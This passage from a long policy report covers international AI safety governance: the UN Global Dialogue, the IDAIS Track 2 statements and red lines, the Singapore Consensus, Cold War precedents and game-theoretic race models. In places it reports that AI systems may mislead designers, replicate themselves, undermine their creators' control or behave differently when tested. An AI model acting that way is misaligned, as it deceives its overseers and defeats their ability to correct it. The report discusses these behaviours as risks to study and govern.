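
The resolution that created the UN Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presented its report at the first session on 6–7 July 2026. The session drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Kratsios had singled out the Dialogue in February for its "general atmosphere of fear", but the United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

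The main written outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records their own observations, so it doesn't commit the governments that attended. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
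- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

Loss of control and the testing of frontier models, two of the Panel's most urgent subjects, are not among the four. The consultations before the session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, help explain why. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The summary matches the Panel's findings on unequal access and harm to children. But developing countries had raised unequal access long before the Panel existed, so the match is weak evidence that the report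 changed anyone's mind.

The session also produced a proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) sees the proposal's main value in technical work among countries outside the US–China rivalry. These countries could agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, and Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum level of this by 2027. The paper also says the proposal cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

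The Dialogue's next session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next report will inform the session. Participants in the July discussion noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, whereas the Panel's members serve until 2029. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor could not abolish the Dialogue, since it rests on a resolution, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority.

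### Laws that draw on the reports

The best evidence of influence on law is second-hand and comes from the same expert discussion. Participants said that the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, cover four categories of risk and draw on both the Safety Report and a state-commissioned report on frontier AI. Bommasani, one of the Safety Report's writers, was also a lead writer of the California report. The Safety Report may therefore have reached legislators partly through people who helped write it, and that kind of influence would be hard to trace in the text of a law.

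Participants also said that the Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law, and that officials or researchers there use it to track risks. They did not identify the law in the published summary, so the claim needs more support. If it is right, legislators in California and China have both borrowed from the report, although the American federal government has withdrawn its support.

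In both cases, the lawmakers took categories from the report, which are easier to adopt than its judgements about how serious a risk is. Shared categories are useful because figures collected under different definitions cannot be compared. New York and California have coordinated on how to define an AI incident for this reason, and the same problem exists between countries. But a government can use the Safety Report's three headings and still conclude that it should do nothing about the risks listed under them.

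There is less to report on technical standards. The July participants welcomed the first European standard to support the AI Act, but the EU adopted that law before the first full Safety Report came out.

### Support from the leading AI power, or independence from it

An assessment has less influence when the government of the leading AI power rejects it. Most of the leading developers are American, and only the US federal government can set nationwide rules for them. Its officials can more easily dismiss findings they never supported. China also has less reason to take burdensome measures based on an account of the risks that its main competitor doesn't accept. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American involvement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China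 cooperated on specific issues.

The opposing argument is that an assessment's value depends on its independence from governments. The United States could withhold its support from the 2026 Safety Report but could not veto it, as the IPCC's procedure would have allowed. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that agreement among 40 scientists already pulls a text towards the centre, so governments should take the Panel's report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A text that also had to satisfy the American and Chinese governments would probably be milder still. According to Mila, the co-chairs avoided policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the Panel's work.

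The arguments for independence and for American support are both sound. Independence protects a report's content, while American support would mainly help to get the report used. A report can have both, since the United States backed the 2025 edition without controlling its content.

Writers might also compromise their independence by softening findings to keep their remaining government backers, because they know a government can withdraw its support with almost no consequences. The 2026 Safety Report shows little sign of this, since Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence of risk in drafts that American officials were reading. The UN Panel is more vulnerable to this pressure because it depends on voluntary donations and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in 2027.

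The American refusal has so far probably reduced the assessments' influence more than their accuracy. State legislators and companies can make up for some of that lost influence, as California's example suggests, but they cannot share the results of the federal government's own tests or negotiate with Beijing. The Trump administration will need a common description of the risks for the talks with China that it agreed to in September 2026, and its officials can take one from either report without endorsing it.

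## Scientists' dialogues between China and the West

Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks in September 2026, after three years of unofficial talks between scientists. American and Chinese researchers at these unofficial meetings have signed texts that neither government would accept. In March 2024, for example, they proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found its AI regulations good enough. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and China would be unlikely to let foreigners audit its laws.

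Scientists can sign such a text because it binds nobody. They sign in their own names, no ministry has to clear the wording, and they can leave open who would do the auditing. Organisers also tend to invite people who already take the risks seriously, so participants agree more easily than AI researchers in general would.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientist-led exchanges can make safety talks less political, because scientists rely on evidence and admit uncertainty more readily than political leaders. This argument is more convincing for a joint list of research questions than for a joint demand for regulation, which is political even when scientists make it.

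### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, organises the meetings. The forum began as a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

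| Meeting | Partners | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models; outside audits; shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans; safety cases; research on verification |
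| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety evaluations; verifiable red lines; systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

Nineteen people, four of them from Chinese institutions, signed the Ditchley statement. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line, but they did not say where the red lines should be. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese.

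They drew the lines five months later in Beijing. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
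- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from Chinese organisations, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The group agreed on the text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though FAR.AI housed the organisers at the time and had reason to describe the reception warmly. A Financial Times report, reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists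 Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement".

Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to dispute. The signatories knew this and asked researchers to turn the lines into tests before any system came near one. Three of the five lines also forbid an ability, even if a system never uses it. By the London meeting two years later, the scientists reported that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and gave substantial help in writing virology laboratory protocols. By that account, AI systems had come close to at least two of the lines and may have crossed them, and none of the proposed enforcement existed.

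FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that the Venice meeting was about enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities. National authorities would agree in advance how to report incidents and what to do in an emergency. Before deploying a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. New funds would pay for research into how a state could check the claims of developers and, eventually, of other states.

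Futurism called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks, which is a fair criticism, although the earlier Beijing list was more specific. Officials can sometimes sign statements that a government would not. Ong Chen Hui, for example, signed the Venice statement while serving as an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

The Shanghai statement says that "some AI systems today already demonstrate" both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) newsletter observes. Signatories of the Shanghai statement included a researcher from Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that advises on policy and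 sets standards.

In London, the participants drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They shifted their focus from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. They warned that "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay a release, under "a legal compact" as well as voluntary promises. The statement does not mention red lines. Governments can accept a delay more easily than a ban. The focus on non-state actors also makes agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists and neither has to discuss its own hackers.

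The English and Chinese versions, both in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), differ slightly. The English text says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote defines non-state actors as non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one defines them as actors without a government's authorisation, which could exclude a private hacker hired by a state. These look like hurried mistakes, and they don't change what the signatories asked for. Government negotiators would probably have caught them, but would have needed much longer than three days.

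### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought scientists together for the narrower purpose of agreeing on what researchers should study. Max Tegmark of MIT told Euronews that the Paris summit in February had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", which the Singapore conference was meant to correct.

An eight-member committee, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, prepared the draft that the participants then revised. The committee worked from the Safety Report and from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute. It left out policy, and contributors spoke for themselves rather than their employers. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide the research into three areas:

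- **Assessment** measures how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without a risk of theft.
- **Development** covers specifying how a system should behave, building it to behave that way, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. It extends to tracking AI across the wider economy and helping society adapt.

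The border between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to development if it is part of the product, and to control if an operator adds it from outside. This ambiguity matters little in practice because the division is meant to organise research rather than assign responsibility.

After a second conference in May 2026, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience. It had been part of control, but the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and open-weight models, which they estimate to be three to 12 months behind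 the frontier. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

Chinese participation in the work has grown. People from Chinese organisations held two of the eight seats on the 2025 committee and five of the 14 on its successor, and Concordia AI supplied one of the three lead writers in 2026. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed to the second edition, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of the four Chinese companies appears on the 2025 list. No Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, so the Singapore process has included people whom that larger assessment missed.

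Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes contributed to both editions, but neither edition's list of contributors includes anyone from a US federal agency.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Most Track 2 dialogues publish much less. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua centre. Fu also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

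The group discusses military AI, which the Safety Report and the UN Panel largely leave out. Its topics have included which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how people should supervise such weapons. Participants have also worked on a shared glossary. This is useful because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on preventing accidents may seem to be proposing talks on national defence.

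Over seven years of meetings among many of the same people, each side learns things it could not learn at a three-day conference, such as which of the other's positions are firm and who listens to whom at home. But outsiders can hardly judge the results.

### Chinese organisations in the dialogues

Concordia AI has taken part in nearly all of these processes. It is independent of the government but works closely with official bodies. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, wrote China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. In July 2025, Concordia AI held a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres on early warning and crisis coordination.

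The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is closer to the state. This coalition of leading Chinese institutions was launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance" but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. In July 2025, an official of China's main economic planning agency said that institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation by an official.

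At the same event, CAICT released a new version of the voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to join international dialogues on safety. But the new version does not define those risks, and it drops the earlier references to agents and AI in robots. The companies' published accounts of what they do are fairly generic.

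Foreign scientists therefore have several Chinese partners, but none that can speak for the country. CnAISDA comes closest, but it has no evident power over companies.

### How the Pugwash conferences reached officials

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for meetings such as IDAIS, draws on comparable past events and the literature on Track 2 diplomacy. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including one from China, first met in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

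Pugwash had influence mainly because some participants also advised their governments. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. The Soviet authorities decided who could travel, so the Soviet participants were often people their government listened to.

The negotiations on a nuclear test ban show that scientists' dialogues can influence what governments propose without necessarily producing agreement. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil because instruments abroad could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a partial substitute. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy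 three such stations and two or three inspections a year. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

An idea from an unofficial meeting reached a head of government within three months but did not settle the dispute. Pugwash scientists probably had more effect on missile defence. In the 1960s, American scientists tried to persuade sceptical Soviet colleagues that defences would speed up the arms race, and some of those colleagues later took the argument to their own leaders. The two countries limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who used Soviet sources, gives the scientists part of the credit, but high costs and poor technical prospects also pushed both governments towards a deal.

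Like Pugwash, IDAIS has had access to officials on one side. It reports meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but names no serving American official at any of its first four dialogues. Many early Pugwash scientists had worked on nuclear weapons, whereas most IDAIS signatories are professors who see frontier models from outside the companies that develop them. The company researchers in Singapore are closer to the early Pugwash scientists in this respect.

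### Signs of influence

The clearest signs of possible influence from IDAIS are in Chinese research and industry. A July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. The team applied it to 18 models. The framework closely matches four of the five Beijing red lines, and its early-warning indicators resemble the thresholds proposed in Venice. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But Western companies had been publishing similar thresholds since 2023, so IDAIS was at most one of several influences on the framework.

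Zhipu AI was the only company from mainland China to join the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. It promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit but did not. Also at Seoul, Concordia AI urged governments to take inspiration from the five red lines. Concordia was already close to the dialogues, so its appeal is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone new.

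Evidence about Chinese leaders is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American research institute that favours an international agreement. Xi's wording is close to the scientists', but China had already called for AI to remain under human control in an initiative published in October 2023, before the first IDAIS statement. Hinton, Yao and others met a member of the Politburo, China's top leadership group, in July 2025. The official account mentions the need to balance progress with safety but not which risks they discussed.

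Two agreements between the American and Chinese governments resemble earlier unofficial work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject close to the Brookings–Tsinghua discussions. But the United States had already adopted that policy in 2022, so the idea need not have come from the scientists. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles what IDAIS requested in Venice and what the Shanghai workshop examined. The breach of Hugging Face two months earlier is a simpler explanation for the timing, though unofficial talks may still have helped by making a channel look practical.

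The scientists' calls for safety research funding have had little success. In the statements from Ditchley and Beijing, they asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice the signatories asked for "a significant fraction", and in London they named no share. The Singapore Consensus has had slightly more success. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, welcomed offers of funding for the research that the Consensus prioritises (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). But a year after the first edition of the Consensus, she still described the funded projects as a hope.

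### Authority, freedom to dissent and commitments

Nobody at these meetings can commit a government, and some American specialists think this limits the meetings severely. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China scholar at Brookings, stressed the need for official talks with a "green light from the top in China". Chan is right that agreements between governments need such talks, but scientists' lack of authority lets them sign ambitious texts, and officials can later adopt an idea without admitting where they found it. The more serious weakness is that these statements have few readers in Washington, where the current administration dismisses many of the risks in them as speculative.

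Chinese participants face limits that their Western colleagues do not. Most work for state universities or state-backed laboratories, so their signatures cannot be treated as purely private opinions. None of the statements criticises Chinese policy or mentions surveillance, and outsiders cannot learn which objections Chinese scientists kept to themselves. Still, the signatories have not simply repeated the official line, since they asked for international audits and for ways to verify what states say about their own AI. Because of the limits on Chinese scientists, their signatures also suggest that Beijing tolerates the position, whereas an American professor's signature reveals almost nothing about the White House's view.

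The complaint that talk replaces commitments has the most support in the scientists' own texts. In the second Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. More agreement on research priorities would not strengthen those incentives, and a company can send someone to Singapore and sign a voluntary pledge without changing its plans for releasing its next model.

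The complaint counts against the dialogues, however, only if governments are using them as an excuse to avoid a treaty, and there is little sign of this. The United States declined to sign even the 2026 Safety Report, which would have committed it to much less than a treaty, so cancelling the scientists' meetings would not have produced a treaty. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings audience that the best near-term result may be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Neither side would have to make a binding promise to take part.

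Any later commitment would also need technical groundwork. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a security scholar at Tsinghua who contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, proposes that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before deployment, and how outsiders can check a system without seeing its weights or trade secrets. Dong accepts that politics will still affect where the red lines go. The same problem arose with the black boxes of 1962, when the two governments agreed on the instruments but then disagreed over the number of inspections.

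## Why rival states might cooperate on safety

Scientists can sign a joint statement because they agree with it, but a government also has to consider what its rival would gain and whether the rival would keep its word. Rivals can still cooperate despite these worries. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a safety device and measured each other's nuclear tests while each kept thousands of warheads ready to fire at the other.

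### What a government can gain

The most obvious reason to cooperate is that harm crosses borders. A government can regulate its own developers, but criminals can still attack its hospitals with a model released in another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to control AI risks even within the country that adopts it. The paper adds that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and that this pressure may grow as AI improves. Rivalry thus makes common rules more useful, but it also makes each government reluctant to regulate first. Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the United States and China to combat another cross-border harm, money laundering through cryptocurrency.

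A country may also help its rival prevent accidents because it could be harmed by them too. The United States shared the safety device for this reason.

Cooperation can also keep rivals from misjudging each other. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing may prepare for a threat that doesn't exist. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight. Crisis hotlines serve a similar purpose. But even a working arrangement can end when relations get bad enough, as when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

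Finally, rivals can share costs. American and Russian space agencies built the International Space Station with other partners, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor project. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule. Sharing costs is probably the weakest reason to cooperate on AI safety, because safety research is cheap compared with building frontier models, which American and Chinese companies already pay for.

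### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows when these shared interests are enough. Two equally strong states each choose whether to race or to restrain their AI development so that safety work can keep up. If both restrain, each gets 4 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one state races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which each state loses 20 points, even one that restrained. The numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

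The expected cost of the disaster is 20*p*, which comes off every payoff except those for mutual restraint. One state's payoffs are then:

| Its choice | *p* = 2%, rival restrains | *p* = 2%, rival races | *p* = 10%, rival restrains | *p* = 10%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | −0.4 | 4 | −2 |
| Race | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3 | 0 |

At 2%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.6 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that argument. Neither state would have much reason to trust the other's promise of restraint, because each would gain by breaking its own.

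At 10%, a state whose rival restrains does better to restrain too, because restraint is then worth 4 and racing is worth 3. But if the rival races, the disaster may happen anyway, and restraint only gives up the benefits of racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that the rival will restrain, the average value of restraint is 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 6*q* − 2, and the average value of racing is 3*q*. Restraint is therefore better when *q* is above two-thirds.

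The switch between the two situations comes at *p* = 5%, where racing alone has a payoff of exactly 4. Above that level, the trust a state needs is 2/(1 + 20*p*), which falls from 100% at *p* = 5% to 50% at *p* = 15% and 40% at *p* = 20%.

A scientific assessment can therefore make restraint a reasonable choice if it convinces both governments that *p* is 10% rather than 2%. Stronger evidence of danger also reduces how much each government must trust the other. But evidence about AI does not establish what a rival will do. A government that accepts every finding in the Safety Report, but sees only a 60% chance that its rival will show restraint, still does better by racing. To choose restraint, it would need evidence about the rival's conduct, such as inspection results or a record of kept promises. This is why researchers are working on ways to verify AI agreements.

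### Where the game misleads

The game gives both states the same estimate of the risk, *p*, but governments disagree about it. If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%, the less worried one races whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and races too, although it would have kept an agreement. Each government must therefore be convinced of the danger and know that the other is convinced. A public assessment that both have endorsed can help with this in a way that secret intelligence cannot. The American refusal to sign the 2026 Safety Report did some damage to this mutual confidence, because it gave Beijing a reason to think that Washington considers the risk low.

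In the game, racing alone is only slightly better than mutual restraint. But if a lone racer could gain lasting military dominance worth 14 instead of 5, racing would remain the better reply to restraint until *p* reached 50%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer that if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risks of war between great powers and of loss of control. They conclude that states face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument works only if leaders take those dangers seriously, so the dispute over *p* applies here too.

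The game assumes that one racer creates as much danger as two. Suppose instead that the risk is 10% with one racer and 25% with two. If its rival races, a state's payoff is then −3 for racing and −2 for restraint, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. With these payoffs, a state no longer needs to trust its rival once the second racer adds more than ten percentage points to the risk. Two hurried projects offer more chances for an accident, and each leaves the other less time to work on safety, but it is unclear whether a second racer would add that much risk in practice.

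Private companies, rather than states, build most frontier models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two equal players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players. If a single racer is enough to create the danger, the trust needed in each rival rises quickly as the number of rivals grows. With five rivals acting independently, each would need a probability of just over 92% of holding back for there to be a two-thirds chance that all five do. A government can reduce this problem by regulating its own companies, but it has to rely on foreign governments to regulate theirs.

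### Published models of AI races

An influential early model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, is more pessimistic than the game above. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Lower safety improves its chance of winning, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Each competitor is tempted to be slightly less careful than the others, so safety falls. A disaster gives everyone a payoff of zero, but losing to a bitter enemy can be just as bad, so a competitor that hates its rival enough has little reason to be careful.

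A model's conclusions about cooperation depend largely on whom it assumes a disaster would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that harms only them. A careful country in this model has less reason to worry about a reckless rival and might even benefit from its failure. The argument for international cooperation depends on disasters that also harm careful countries.

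*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead and the shared disaster can be much worse than losing. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. The model produces four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust either of these outcomes is stable, as in the game at 10%. In Subversion the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

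Their formulas show how much unequal positions matter, assuming that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty about the technology is at the low level used in their first example. If the two states are evenly matched, racing stops being the only stable outcome once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause regardless of what the other did. If one state instead has a 90% chance of winning an equal contest, its lead gives it room to be cautious, and it would pause by itself once a catastrophe was about as bad as victory is good. The laggard may see that caution as a chance to catch up, and would go on racing until the ratio reached about 3.7.

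The leader's caution comes partly from how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. A state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, the leader wins as often as if both had raced. Their pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban on superintelligence. A leader that had to stop completely would give up more, so the results probably overstate how easily it would accept a real moratorium.

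Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence on governments is dated and includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. More recent evidence is mixed, since the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI but agreed to talk to China about it.

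*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest published match to the worked game. It models two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a constant speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities go beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if this risk is low, and if it is high they wait for safety to catch up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both possible. In the worked game, a second racer adds no danger, so it has no equivalent of the high-risk case.

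Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but in the simplest version of the model it cannot rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly could. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A leader whose AI is far enough ahead of safety pauses even while the follower races to catch up. That may be reasonable for a firm maximising profits, but an American president would find it hard to defend if the follower were China.

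Researchers at the American think tank RAND have taken a similar approach. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon add states' beliefs about costs and timing, as well as the returns they earn before the race ends. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up as the race continues, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The models show which beliefs would make restraint rational, but they don't measure the real payoffs or show whether leaders hold those beliefs.

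### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot detonate it. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

The United States shared basic designs for weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviet Union got a useful idea without disclosing anything in return. The United States benefited from a somewhat lower chance of an unauthorised Soviet strike, though it is unclear how much Soviet engineers used the American designs.

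This kind of cooperation needs very little trust. The United States gained if the Soviet Union used the locks and lost almost nothing if it ignored them, so the Americans did not have to predict whether the Soviets would use them. An AI developer would be in the same position if it found a way to prevent dangerous behaviour that it could publish without making a rival's systems more powerful.

In the early 1990s, China reportedly asked for help with similar locks, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. By then, engineers had built the locks much more deeply into the weapons. If AI safety methods develop in the same way, they will be easiest to share early, while they are still simple and separate from the rest of the system.

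### The Joint Verification Experiment

The second case required much more from both sides. In 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the negotiators agreed on most of the text in about three weeks. The text included a promise to exchange previously secret data about their test sites.

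That exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify. American analysts therefore had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves without knowing enough about the rock. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why their estimates were too high. The American formula relied largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. When analysts applied it to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. Estimates of Soviet tests needed a similar downward correction, but an Air Force review panel recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

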